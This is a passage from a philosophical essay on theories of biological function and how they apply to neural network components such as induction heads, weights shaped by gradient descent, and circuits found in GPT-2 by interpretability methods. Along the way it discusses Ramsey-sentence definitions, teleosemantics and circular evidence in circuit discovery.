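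This gives a new answer to how a kidney's filtering can explain why the kidney is there. Yesterday's filtering helped keep alive the body that maintains the kidney today. The account also offers a standard for what parts should do. A self-maintaining system must behave in certain ways to keep existing, and Mossio and colleagues take these conditions of existence as its norms. The definition doesn't refer to functions, a designer or anyone's curiosity.

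The account has other problems. A heart that cannot pump fails (a), so it can have the function of pumping only as a member of a type, and the account needs some way to determine its type. Reproductive organs do little to maintain the animal that has them. Mossio and colleagues suggest that these organs help to maintain a larger system made up of successive generations, though they admit that nobody has yet worked out a theory of such systems. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) address this problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. The account also allows supporting glasses to be a function of the nose, though a secondary one, because it belongs to a more complex way of staying alive than the one in which noses warm and moisten air.

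The main objection is that the definition admits too many functions. Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, gives the example of panic disorder. Someone who is anxiously alert to bodily sensations mistakes a harmless one for a sign of disaster, which sets off a panic attack. The attack makes the person more alert and strengthens false beliefs, such as that a certain yoga posture can cause a heart attack. The person then avoids the posture and never learns that it is safe. Each element contributes differently to a cycle that maintains them all. The definition therefore seems to imply that the alertness has the function of keeping the disorder going, whereas psychologists describe panic disorder as a dysfunction.

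Defenders could count only contributions to the survival of the whole organism. Garson replies that this would defeat the purpose of a general theory of organised systems, which its supporters also apply to ecosystems. Defenders might do better to require that the system maintain its own supply of matter and energy, as their description of flames and organisms suggests. The panic cycle does not meet this requirement, because the rest of the body maintains its supply. But the three conditions do not state the requirement clearly, and Garson's example seems to meet them as written. This makes the definition too broad, which is a different fault from circularity.

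An induction head in a finished network has no function under this definition. Its weights stay in a file whether or not the head copies anything, so copying does not help maintain the head. The head could have this kind of function only within a larger system, such as one that includes people who keep the network because it works.

### An argument against every account

The objections to the separate accounts suggest a general argument:

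1. Every part has many effects, so an account of function needs a standard that determines which of them count.
2. The standard must be a function, a goal, an interest or a history.
3. If it is a function or a goal, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.
4. If it is an interest or a history, the account yields no norm. It can say what a part does or did, but not what the part is supposed to do.
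5. So every account either assumes what it should explain or leaves out the norm.

The heart pumps, throbs and adds to the body's weight, so it is hard to deny that an account needs a standard for picking out which of these effects is the heart's function. But the list in premise 2 looks incomplete, because Bigelow and Pargetter use a present tendency to survive, and Mossio and colleagues use a present cycle of maintenance. Calling survival a goal could complete the list, but it would make premise 3 false, because a biologist can say whether an animal is alive without knowing what any of its parts are for.

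Alternatively, these accounts may rely on history after all. Garson has argued that there are no ahistorical theories of function, but Conley (2025) disputes this in *Functions and History*. The organisational account does involve some history, because it explains the heart's present existence partly by its past pumping. If Garson is right, even more depends on whether history can yield a norm.

Premise 3 is true of functions, but it is true of goals only if we can't define goals without mentioning functions. Nagel's analysis of the thermostat suggests that we can for some systems. An account that uses such goals still breaks the rule against mentioning goals, but it isn't circular.

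Only some interests set a standard for the part. A doctor who wants to know how appendicitis develops does not think that the appendix ought to become blocked, so her curiosity sets no standard for it. But a cook who wants a knife for cutting has a standard that a blunt knife fails to meet. Premise 4 is therefore false of some interests, although these are human goals too.

### Whether history can set a standard

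The argument against basing functions on history is that facts about which animals bred, and why, don't imply that anything *ought* to happen. A heart that cannot pump differs from ancestral hearts, but so does an unusually quiet one, and nobody calls a heart defective for being quiet.

A norm can give you a reason to act, as a promise does, or it can just be a standard that people can fail to meet, like the minimum height for a fairground ride, which gives nobody a reason to be tall. We only need the second kind to make sense of malfunction. For example, Garson thinks that parts of tumours have functions, such as resisting immune therapy, because cancer cells undergo a selection process of their own. If a drug disables one of these mechanisms, then on his view the mechanism no longer does what it is for, yet nobody thinks that it ought to have succeeded.

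Still, standards of this sort are easy to find. The average loudness of ancestral hearts is one, and a quiet heart fails to meet it. An etiologist has to explain why pumping sets the relevant standard rather than loudness, and the reason is that only pumping helps explain why there are hearts. This gives a principled way to choose among the many standards that can be drawn from the past, and it mostly matches the distinction doctors make between a diseased organ and an unusual one.

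A sceptic can ask why this standard should count as what something is "supposed to" do. Etiologists can only reply that it fits how people use those words about organs and explains why the organs are there. Neither history nor the organisational account can give a reason why the heart really ought to pump. A flame must stay hot enough to vaporise wax *if* it is to keep burning, but it doesn't follow that it ought to keep burning.

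Mitchell's example of two butterflies shows what history might add. Monarchs taste bad to birds because their caterpillars feed on milkweed, and their bright markings warn birds off. Viceroys, which she describes as palatable, have very similar markings, and birds avoid them because they resemble monarchs. She concludes that the pattern's function is to warn in monarchs and to deceive in viceroys, because its history differs. The example shows that a part's structure alone does not determine its function, but not that only history could, since the two butterflies also differ now in how they taste.

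The general argument therefore fails at premise 4. If a norm is a reason to act, the premise is true of history, but function claims don't need such norms. If a norm is a standard that a part can fail to meet, history can provide one. Some definitions of function are circular, but this argument does not show that all of them must be.

### Defining two heads together

The parts of a system often seem definable only in terms of one another. Someone might define the previous-token head as the one that leaves the information the induction head uses, and the induction head as the one that uses the information the previous-token head leaves. A newcomer could not work out from these definitions which heads they are about, just as they could not learn "buy" and "sell" from entries that define each word by the other.

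David Lewis showed how to define such terms together, using an idea from F. P. Ramsey. In *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), he considers a theory that introduces new terms alongside ones people already understand. We replace each new term with a variable and put "there are things such that" in front. Philosophers call the result the theory's Ramsey sentence. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis compares this to a detective who describes what X, Y and Z did without saying who they are. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then we know who X, Y and Z are, even though the detective described each of them partly by their dealings with the others. Similarly, the equations *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 2 each mention both unknowns, but together they imply that *x* is 6 and *y* is 4.

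For the two heads, we need three conditions:

- *P*(*x*): from each position, head *x* attends to the position just before it, and adds to the current vector a pattern that depends on the preceding token.
- *M*(*x*, *y*): head *y* is in a later layer, and its attention scores depend on the patterns that *x* added, so that it attends most to an earlier position whose pattern matches the current token.
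- *C*(*y*): head *y* raises the probability of the token at the position it attends to.

The Ramsey sentence states that some pair of heads meets all three:

∃*x* ∃*y* [*P*(*x*) ∧ *M*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *C*(*y*)]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ∧ means "and". We can now define both terms:

*x* is a previous-token head if and only if ∃*y* [*P*(*x*) ∧ *M*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *C*(*y*)]

*y* is an induction head if and only if ∃*x* [*P*(*x*) ∧ *M*(*x*, *y*) ∧ *C*(*y*)]

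Each definition mentions a second head, but only as *some* head that meets the conditions, so nobody has to identify one head before looking for the other. In a model with two layers of eight heads each, a researcher could try all 64 pairs. For each pair, she would check where both heads attend, overwrite what *x* adds, and see whether *y* still finds the match. The conditions refer to attention, vectors and probabilities, all of which we can explain without mentioning functions or goals.

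The same method helps with the circle in Bigelow and Pargetter's "healthy" organs. We can describe a set of organs that together move oxygen around the body, instead of defining the heart by what it does for working lungs and the lungs by what they do for a working heart. But the method removes only circles in wording. It cannot bring the two contracts into force, because each would have to be in force before the other, which is impossible.

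The method also does not determine how many pairs fit. If three previous-token heads each supplied the same ten induction heads, 30 pairs would meet the conditions. "An induction head" would still be well defined, but "*the* induction head" would not refer to any one of them. If several heads jointly found the match, perhaps no pair would fit, and the definition would need more variables.

The conditions also have to be specific. If we replaced "attends" and "adds" with variables as well, the sentence would mean only that some parts stand in some relations, which would be true of almost any network with enough parts. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised this problem for a similar view of scientific theories.

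The conditions don't specify what a failing head ought to do. If someone sets *y*'s K weights to zero, *y* fails *M* and is no longer an induction head by this definition. We could relax the definition to include heads that *nearly* fit, but nearly fitting doesn't mean a head is failing at anything. The definition also still applies to the pair when C follows the second A and the network wrongly predicts B. To distinguish the head's function from its errors, we would have to add a condition about its history, a goal or someone's interests, and the norm would come from that condition.

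### Where representation begins

People often describe these heads in richer terms, saying that the vector at B *represents* the fact that A came before it. Millikan and Neander hold that representation depends on function. If they are right, there would be a circle if function also depended on representation.

Bigelow and Pargetter raise this worry about artefacts. One might say that a nutcracker is for cracking nuts because its maker had a plan that represented what it would do. If the plan represents this only because states of the maker's brain have functions, then functions explain representations, which in turn explain functions. But these need not be the same functions. The brain states may have theirs because of natural selection, which requires no plan. The explanation then runs from selection to the brain states, then to the plan, and then to the nutcracker, without returning to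 its start. The account would be circular only if it claimed that all functions come from plans.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that leading theories of mind presuppose representation when people use them to explain how a physical system first came to represent anything. On Wu's demanding standard, a representation must be a state that is about something, the system must use it in a way that depends on what it is about, and it must be able to misrepresent, in a way that counts as an error within the system's own organisation. Wu thinks large language models make it urgent to explain how representation first arises, because they perform well without clearly having such states.

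A theory's presupposition is vicious, in Wu's sense, only if the theory's starting point already belongs to what the theory is meant to explain, so the argument does not fault a theory merely for leaving something unexplained. The idea that people learn concepts by testing hypotheses has a vicious presupposition. To test the hypothesis that a word means "green", you must already be able to think about green things, so you cannot have first acquired the concept this way. Jerry Fodor accepted this consequence and concluded that experience triggers our basic concepts and that we do not learn them.

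The charge is weaker against teleosemantics, the theory that the functions of the mechanisms that produce and use a state determine what it represents. Wu grants that natural selection doesn't presuppose representation, but claims that the organism's use of the state does. Selection can favour a state for guiding behaviour only if something in the organism already responds to it, and Wu describes such an organism as already using the state as a representation.

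But a state can guide behaviour before it represents anything. A bacterium might contain a molecule that becomes more concentrated near food and makes the bacterium swim straight on. Chemistry can describe all of this. If selection then favours such bacteria because the molecule leads them to food, a teleosemantic theorist can say that in later generations its concentration represents food nearby. Likewise, the first organ that pumped did so before pumping was its function. Wu needs to show that the earlier response must already depend on what the state is *about*, and the fact that the state guides behaviour doesn't show this.

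Wu could reply that the molecule is too simple, since nothing in the bacterium treats a misleading concentration as an error. That may be right, and teleosemantics would then need to explain how richer representations arise. By Wu's own distinction, however, the theory would then be incomplete but would not viciously presuppose anything. Wu also limits the conclusion to the theories the paper examines, and allows that a theory without this structure could refute it.

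## Whether training selects a network's parts for their effects

An etiological account of an induction head's function can appeal only to the head's own earlier states, because the head has no ancestors. Training turned each state into the next by slightly changing the weights. Some philosophers think this history is enough to give the head a function, because training keeps what lowers the loss and alters what raises it.

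### Training as selection

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make the claim in its simplest form. Natural selection tends to keep traits that increase fitness, and training tends to keep weight configurations that reduce prediction error. They hold that a configuration's function "is determined by its role in minimizing the loss function during training". They note that mutations are random while training moves each weight towards lower loss, but they think this difference is irrelevant to theories that explain representation in terms of function.

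Coelho Mollo and Millière take a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023). As Beckmann and Queloz report in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), they argue that states acquire functions through a history of selection for certain effects, and that training is selection through learning. This would explain how a feature's activity can be a mistake. The language model Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is strongly active when the input concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers forced its activity to ten times the usual maximum, the model, asked about its physical form, claimed to be the bridge. The feature's activity in that conversation was a mistake if its function is to represent the bridge, but merely unusual if it has no function.

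Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, asks which effects training selects for, and answers using Nicholas Shea's list of processes that can make a disposition last: natural selection, contribution to the survival of a single organism or system, and learning from feedback. A result counts as a success if earlier results of the same kind helped create or reinforce the disposition that produced it. For example, frogs snap at small black flying things, and this disposition lasted because those things were usually nutritious, so a frog that catches one with no food value has failed.

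Language models first learn to predict the next token. Williams argues that this stage selects only for probable text, because the loss depends only on which token came next. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but successful at its task. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings guide further training. People judge the responses on honesty, among other things, so Williams thinks this stage selects for answers that are true or otherwise appropriate. By that standard, "Warsaw" would be a failure. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière also emphasise this stage, though they allow that some models can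 refer to the world in limited domains without it.

The two stages probably differ less than Williams suggests. The second network's ratings correlate with truth only imperfectly, as probable text does. Truth also affects the first stage, since people wrote "Warsaw" in the training text largely because Warsaw is the capital. In both stages, facts about Poland affect the weights through what people write or prefer. Williams can reply that people judge the model's own answers only in the later stage. This difference is real, but it may not determine exactly which effect training selected for.

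Williams discusses the tasks of whole models. For a part of a model, the corresponding definition would be:

A component *x* has the function of doing F if and only if training gave *x* its weights partly because *x*'s doing F lowered the loss.

This definition handles the induction head well. The heat the head produces isn't one of its functions, because heat isn't part of the loss calculation. Its wrong predictions aren't either, because they raised the loss and so don't explain why the head has its weights. If someone later sets its K weights to zero, the head can no longer copy, but copying is still its function because its history hasn't changed, so the head is malfunctioning. Cummins's definition could not give the last two results. But it is not obvious that gradient descent provides the kind of history that the selection-based definition requires.

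### One network and no rivals

Millikan's and Neander's definitions apply only to things that reproduce or that come from copying. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, calls this restriction arbitrary. His earlier paper, *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (2016), defends a wider theory, in which a trait's function is the activity that caused its differential reproduction *or* its differential retention (lasting longer than others) within a population. Neurons, for example, have no offspring, but some outlast others because of their shape or connections. A baby may also come to use a piercing cry more than a softer one because the piercing cry brings its father more reliably. Garson thinks that what persists in such cases acquires a new function. His main argument is that the wider theory explains why a part is there and how it can malfunction just as well as the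 narrower definitions do.

The words "within a population" exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, but nobody thinks a rock's hardness is for resisting erosion. Garson defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Scattered rocks don't form one, because the hardness of one rock doesn't affect how long another lasts.

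Gradient descent seems to fail this test. It adjusts a single network and discards no rivals. It doesn't even keep whole configurations of weights, as Goldstein and Levinstein's comparison suggests, because most weights change a little at most steps. Engineers sometimes train several networks and keep the best one, but this mainly explains why they have that network rather than how an induction head formed inside it.

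One reply is that learning doesn't need a population. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says that natural selection acts on populations while learning acts on systems. In both cases, something has features that affect its outputs, the outputs have effects, and feedback from those effects determines which features last. Butlin follows Shea in treating the two processes as separate sources of function, without looking for a single rule that covers both. This avoids Boorse's well-known counterexample, in which a leak in a gas hose persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, since neither natural selection nor learning keeps the leak there.

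A list like this needs a reason to include some processes and not others. Shea's reason is that natural selection and learning both build complex systems that reliably produce certain outcomes. Butlin adds that forms of learning themselves have functions, which come from evolution or design. If a process had to have such a function to count as learning, the definition of a component's function would rely on the function of the training program, which would depend on what its designers intended. This wouldn't be circular, because the two functions are different, but it would break the rule against mentioning functions. Describing gradient descent only by its update rule avoids this problem.

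Another reply is that the population is inside the network and its members are the parts. A small example shows how far this works.

### Two weights and one target

Suppose a network takes two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and its output is *a*·*x*₁ + *b*·*x*₂. The target is *x*₁ itself. Both inputs average zero with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so *x*₂ is a fair substitute for *x*₁. The loss is half the mean squared error, which works out as

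*L* = ½[(1 − *a*)² + *b*² − 1.6(1 − *a*)*b*]

The loss is lowest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. At each step, gradient descent then changes *b* by the rule

*b* ← 0.9*b* + 0.08(1 − *a*)

where 1 − *a* is the share of *x*₁ that *a* does not yet supply. After *t* steps,

*a* = 1 − 0.5(0.98ᵗ + 0.82ᵗ) and *b* = 0.5(0.98ᵗ − 0.82ᵗ)

| Step | *a* | *b* | Loss | Loss with *b* removed |
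|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.032 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.0009 | 0.0022 |

At first the output is too small, and more of either input improves it, so both weights grow. As *a* keeps growing, less of *x*₂ is needed, and after step 13 *b* shrinks. Yet removing *b* at step 100 would still make the loss about two and a half times as large. Given *a* at that step, the best value for *b* is about 0.053, and *b* is about 0.066, so training is reducing *b*, but setting it to zero would overshoot. The best value falls towards zero as *a* approaches 1. An ablation at step 100 would correctly show that *b* contributes, but not that training is gradually removing it.

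We can call *b*'s contribution "filling in", because it uses *x*₂ to supply part of what *a* still leaves out. The accounts of function differ on when *b* is for filling in.

| Account | Step 0 | Step 13 | Step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins, for the capacity to approximate *x*₁ | no function | filling in | filling in |
| Nanay's modal theory, with low loss in place of fitness | filling in | filling in | filling in |
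| Contribution to the goal of low loss | no function | filling in | filling in |
| Training history, all of it | no function | filling in | filling in |
| Training history, recent steps only | no function | filling in | filling in, but fading |
| Garson, with *a* as the only rival | no function | no function | no function |

Under Nanay's theory, *b* has a function before it has done anything, because filling in *would* help. Under the goal-contribution account, it has one only while the training program is still correcting the weights. Under the account that counts all of training, *b* keeps its function even when it is practically zero, much as ostrich wings would still be for flying if we counted distant ancestors.

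Counting only recent steps avoids this, but what that account implies at step 100 is less clear, because every recent update has made *b* smaller. *b* is falling by about 2 per cent at each step, whereas under the update rule it would fall by 10 per cent if *a* left nothing for *b* to fill in. The filling-in therefore explains why *b* is still as large as it is, though it no longer makes *b* grow. Selection can likewise shrink an organ that is bigger than the animal now needs without eliminating it, and such an organ still seems to have its function.

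Garson's idea of a population draws a useful distinction even inside one network. The weights *a* and *b* affect each other's chances, because the more *a* supplies, the less the update rule adds to *b*. A third input, unrelated to the others, might have a weight *c* that starts at 0.3 and falls by 10 per cent at every step. It neither affects *a* and *b* nor is affected by them, so it disappears without competing with anything, like a soft rock on a beach. But Garson's theory also gives the most surprising result, which is that *b* has no function even at step 13, when removing it would nearly triple the loss. This is because *a* is larger than *b* from the first step onwards, so *b* never outlasts its only rival. If the network also had a poorer substitute for *x*₁, *b* might outlast that one and so gain a function, although its own contribution would be much the same. Whether a weight's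 contribution explains its size seems more relevant to what the weight is for than whether it outlasts a rival.

A neuron that loses out dies, but *b* stays in the network and only its value changes. This makes *b* more like the baby's disposition to use a particular cry, which becomes stronger or weaker.

### Effects that have not happened yet

At the start of training, *b* is zero, so it has never contributed to an output. The first update raises it to 0.08 because *x*₂ rises and falls with the missing part of the output, so a larger *b* *would* lower the loss. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, describe training as checking whether small changes to the weights "would have made the score lower or higher". An etiological definition requires effects that a part or its predecessors really had, and *b* had none before this update.

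The difficulty continues after the first step. The update rule carries over 90 per cent of *b* and adds an amount that depends entirely on what *a* leaves out, so what *b* has already contributed never increases *b*. In natural selection, by contrast, a trait's past effects can make it more common. In one of Garson's examples, zebras' stripes deter biting flies, and stripes spread because striped zebras had more offspring. The difference between random and directed change, which Goldstein and Levinstein set aside, therefore matters to a definition that refers to past effects.

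One possible reply is to compare gradient descent with a cruder way of training. Suppose a program changes the weights at random and keeps a change only if the loss falls. This is selection in the ordinary sense, because the program tries alternatives and discards those that don't lower the loss. It could end with nearly the same weights as gradient descent. If only the random method gave parts functions, two nearly identical networks could differ in what all their parts are for, just because one engineer calculated the slope and the other used trial and error. But *b* is there for the same reason in both networks, which is that the output improved when it included more of *x*₂.

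This is a good reason to widen the definition. A component has the function of doing F if training gave it its weights partly because its doing F, *or doing more of it*, lowered the loss. The wider definition still mentions neither functions nor goals, but it gives up the idea that a part's function always comes from what something did in the past. The function can now come from a calculation of what a change would do instead.

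Parts that depend on one another need this change less. Suppose the output is *c*·*d*·*x*₁, so that the input passes through two weights in turn, and the target is still *x*₁. Each update adds 0.1*d*(1 − *cd*) to *c* and 0.1*c*(1 − *cd*) to *d*. If both weights are zero, neither ever grows. If they start small and equal, and the steps are small, their product *p* grows at a rate proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*)

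Biologists use the same equation for a favoured variant that makes up a share *p* of a simple population. The variant spreads slowly while it is rare, then faster, then slowly again as its rivals run out. The two weights likewise grow faster the more they already contribute, until little error is left. The weights' past effects help explain why they are there, although 1 − *p* is the remaining error here and the rivals' share of the population in biology.

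The induction circuit is a chain of this kind. A record of the preceding token lowers the loss only if a later head uses it, and that head can find a match only if the record exists. In the simplified model that Muşat and colleagues studied, the three quantities behind the circuit grew together as the loss dropped. Circuits may therefore fit an etiological definition better than single weights do.

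### Parts that form and fade

Real networks also develop parts that they later lose. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work by Nanda and colleagues (2023) on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Early in training, the network had memorised the examples, so it answered all of them correctly but did badly on new ones. By about 10,000 passes through the data, it had developed a general method that places the numbers on a circle and adds them there, and it did well on new examples too. It then lost the components that had stored the memorised answers.

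Researchers call such a sudden change from memorising to generalising "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz report that measures of the network's complexity, such as the length of its shortest description, usually fall during this change, as if the network no longer stored the examples it had memorised.

The memorising components seem to have gone through the same stages as *b*. They grew because they lowered the loss, and they faded after another part had taken over the same cases. On an account that uses recent history, they were for reproducing stored answers and then stopped being for that. But the loss alone doesn't easily explain why they faded, because a network that already gets every training example right has little error left, so few updates would change it much.

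Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. A component then lasts only if it lowers the loss enough to make up for the shrinkage. Training with weight decay is closer to natural selection than plain gradient descent is, because components that do nothing useful disappear.

Training doesn't remove every substitute. If we add 0.05(*a*² + *b*²) to the loss in the two-weight example, which has the effect of weight decay, *a* settles at about 0.81 and *b* at about 0.14. The added term penalizes one large weight more than two smaller ones, so *b* stays permanently. The same weight in the same network can therefore have a lasting or a temporary function, depending on whether the training rule includes this term.

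The order in which parts form and fade suggests, but doesn't prove, that one part faded because another had taken over. Removing a part from the finished network doesn't prove it either, as *b* shows at step 100. Interfering with training is the most direct test. If a head is there because copying lowers the loss, fewer such heads should form when something else does the copying. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, the networks with a separate copying device did form far fewer. This is good evidence that the heads' copying helps explain why ordinary training produces them.

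### Is low loss a goal?

When Goldstein and Levinstein dismiss the difference between random and directed change, they say that in both cases optimisation "creates a clear sense of a goal". If their argument depended on this, training would give parts functions only by way of a goal, and the etiological account would become a goal-contribution account. A network and its training program may well have a goal in the sense that a thermostat does, but the definition doesn't have to mention it. It refers to the loss as a number and to the rule by which that number affects the weights.

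Suppose an engineer leaves out a minus sign, and the program raises the loss at every step. Parts then grow because they make the predictions worse. If we replace "lowered" with "raised" in the definition, it implies that these parts are for making bad predictions, although the engineer wanted good ones. The general definition should therefore refer to whichever direction the updates actually take. Whether a part fits the definition then depends on how the program works, not on what anyone wants from it.

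The parts of a network can have different functions even if they all grew because they lower the loss. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a bank that asks an adviser to find rules for granting loans that will improve its finances. If he says that he looks for loans that will improve its finances, he is holding something back, since he must be looking for some other property *because* it helps the bank. They argue that the same is true of software trained on the bank's overall financial health. The training target explains *why* the program detects a property, but not *which* property it detects. Similarly, low loss explains why *b* grew, but *b*'s function is filling in. Cappelen and Dever leave open where an AI system's purposes come from, and list as candidates its designers' intentions, its own survival, and the needs of people and machine together.

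Butlin has an independent reason to separate functions from goals. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the outputs do not affect later inputs. AlexNet, a network that labels pictures, learned in this way. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a reward, and each output affects what the system encounters next. A system called DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. It keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *m*) of the total reward to expect after making move *m* in state *s*, and adjusts this estimate in the direction of

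*R* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *m*′) − *Q*(*s*, *m*)

Here *R* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, *m*′ is the best move there, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. Suppose a move earns no immediate reward but leads to a state whose best move has an estimated value of 10. If γ is 0.9 and the first move's estimate is 0, the formula gives 9, and the first move's estimate rises. In this way DQN comes to make moves because of what they lead to.

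Butlin thinks that only systems with a history of this kind have goals. AlexNet's parts have functions, because training stabilised them for their effects, but AlexNet itself has no goal. Next-token prediction resembles supervised learning, since the model's guesses during training don't change the text that comes next. So an induction head can be for copying in a network that has no goals. Reinforcement learning might later give the network goals in Butlin's sense, but the head's function wouldn't depend on them. A thermostat has a goal only in a wider sense, and Butlin's distinction doesn't settle whether training is goal-directed in that sense. It does show that we can ascribe functions to a network's parts on the basis of training without ascribing goals to the network.

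John Wentworth, Ramana Kumar and Steve Petersen consider a way to identify a thing's function without relying on its history in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024). Wentworth suggests looking for the thing's shortest description. If this has the form "whatever scores highest on this objective, within these constraints", and every other kind of description is much longer, the thing is well modelled as optimised for that objective. For example, if a network was trained to play Go, knowing its size and the loss it was trained on should shorten the description of its weights. Wentworth adds that the weights would still look quite random, but if training started from truly random numbers, no description could shorten the randomness that remained. The test also works for a heart that formed by accident in a swamp, because it concerns the heart's structure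 and not its origin.

In physics, the principle of least action describes nearly everything as minimising a certain quantity, so the test would seem to imply that nearly everything is for minimising it. Wentworth answers that we should count only what an objective adds to what we already know. The three accept that the result then depends partly on the observer's background knowledge. Petersen also doubts whether a short description of the heart implies that it is *supposed* to pump.

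The proposal is less useful for heads and circuits because it applies to whole things. When asked about a jigsaw puzzle, Wentworth assigns the purpose of fitting together to the puzzle, not to its pieces. The description of the Go network likewise includes the loss but not what any particular neuron does. The proposal could therefore supply the goal in a goal-contribution account, but it doesn't replace an account of what the parts are for.

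### The same part at every step

An etiological definition has to connect a part with its past. Nanay argued that for hearts this connection already relies on function, because only its function makes an organ a heart. We can trace the history of a single weight such as *b* without knowing what it is for, because the program stores it in the same place throughout training and calculates each new value from the last one. An attention head likewise keeps its layer and number. These connections are simpler than the one between your heart and your mother's, which depends on inherited mechanisms of development.

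Identifying parts by a fixed position has limits. A head might copy early in training and do something else later, as a forelimb can change from crawling to flying. An etiologist can treat this case as Neander and Rosenberg treated limbs, by dividing the history where the explanation of the head's weights changes. Position is also useless for comparing separately trained networks, because the third head in one doesn't correspond to the third head in another. To say that induction heads *in general* are for copying, we have to classify heads by something else, such as what they do.

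Features are harder to trace because they have no fixed position. Training can rotate a feature's direction in activation space, split the feature or merge it with another. One could trace a feature by choosing the closest direction after each small update, much as Capraru links organs from one generation to the next. This should work when the directions are far apart. But networks can represent more features than they have neurons. The directions are then closer together, and several may be about equally close to the feature's previous direction.

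Researchers could instead match features by what they respond to, counting two directions as the same feature if both become active for the Golden Gate Bridge. This relies on what the features do, so it isn't circular. But a damaged feature that stopped responding to the bridge would no longer be that feature, so it could not malfunction. Counting it as the same feature because it is *supposed* to respond to the bridge would bring back Nanay's circle.

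The same problem arises for circuits, and even for the two weights. If we trace parts by their position, there are two, one that grows and one that grows and then fades. If we trace them by their task, a single part supplies *x*₁. That part consists of both weights at step 13 and almost entirely of *a* by the end.

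## Picking out a network's parts by what they do, then saying what they are for

If we describe a part as whatever supplies *x*₁, the description already names its task. Researchers pick out most circuits in real networks in much the same way. They start with a finished network and something it can do, look for the parts responsible, and then say what those parts are for. They seldom trace a part's history through training, which is far harder. But if they chose a part because it does something, they learn little from finding that it does it.

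### From a task to a named part

The best-known early study of this kind is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They first chose a task, which was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". They then built a dataset by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured how far the network's raw score for the right name exceeded its score for the other name. Averaged over 100,000 sentences, the difference was 3.56, and the right name had the higher score 99.3 per cent of the time.

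Next, they chose attention heads as the network's parts and did not intervene on the neurons. Other researchers might have chosen neurons, features, or the connections between components. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat this choice as a hypothesis, since a method can give good results for one kind of part even if the computation depends on another. The choice did leave something out in GPT-2 small, where removing a single block of neurons usually did little harm, but removing all the blocks after the first layer made the network unable to do the task.

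Then they overwrote the output of individual heads with each head's average output over similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserves what the head contributes to the grammar but removes information about which name occurs twice. Other researchers overwrite activity with zeros, or use patching, which copies a part's activity from a run on one input into a run on another.

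The researchers worked backwards from the output and kept the heads that made a difference. Three late heads directly raised the score of the right name, and four others reduced the attention that those three gave to "John". Earlier heads supplied the information that "John" had already appeared. The final circuit contained 26 heads, and when the researchers overwrote all the others, the difference between the two names' scores was still 87 per cent of its usual size.

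Finally, they named each group of heads after its apparent role. They called the three late heads Name Movers because these heads attend to a name and copy it. To check the copying, they passed names through each head's O and V tables. The same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

Programs now do much of the searching. As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, explain, a typical program scores every connection on each example, averages the scores, and keeps the smallest set of high-scoring connections that reproduces enough of the behaviour, generally at least 80 per cent. They measure this by the circuit's faithfulness:

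*f*(*C*) = [*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)] / [*m*(*G*) − *m*(∅)]

Here *m* measures performance on the task, *C* is the circuit with everything else overwritten, *G* is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component overwritten. A circuit scores 1 if it does as well as the whole network and 0 if it does only as well as the fully overwritten one.

### When the selection rule comes back as a finding

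In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse set of components and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the network's performance on a task, and they note that this definition deliberately depends on the method. Under such a definition, every circuit for a task reproduces that task, so saying that the circuit's function is to perform the task only restates the rule used to select it. Similarly, a company that hires only people who pass a typing test doesn't need to watch its staff work to know that they can all type.

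The search can still discover something. Nothing guaranteed that 26 heads would be enough for Wang and colleagues' task, and a random set of the same size might have failed. The claim that the Name Movers copy names also adds information, and the researchers checked it separately. But if we chose these parts because they reproduce the task, we add nothing by saying they are for the task.

This is a fault in the evidence, not in the definition. A circular definition uses function to say what functions are, whereas evidence is circular if we would have obtained the same result whether or not the claim was true. For example, the definition based on training history isn't circular, but a researcher who selects heads because they copy, and then cites their copying as proof that they meet the definition, has no independent evidence. A better experiment would fix this without changing the definition.

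One could instead define a circuit's function as the task used to find it, but that would make the claim trivially true. Under this definition, a damaged circuit could not malfunction, because it would no longer be a circuit for the task. A set of parts could also gain a function just because somebody put together an odd dataset.

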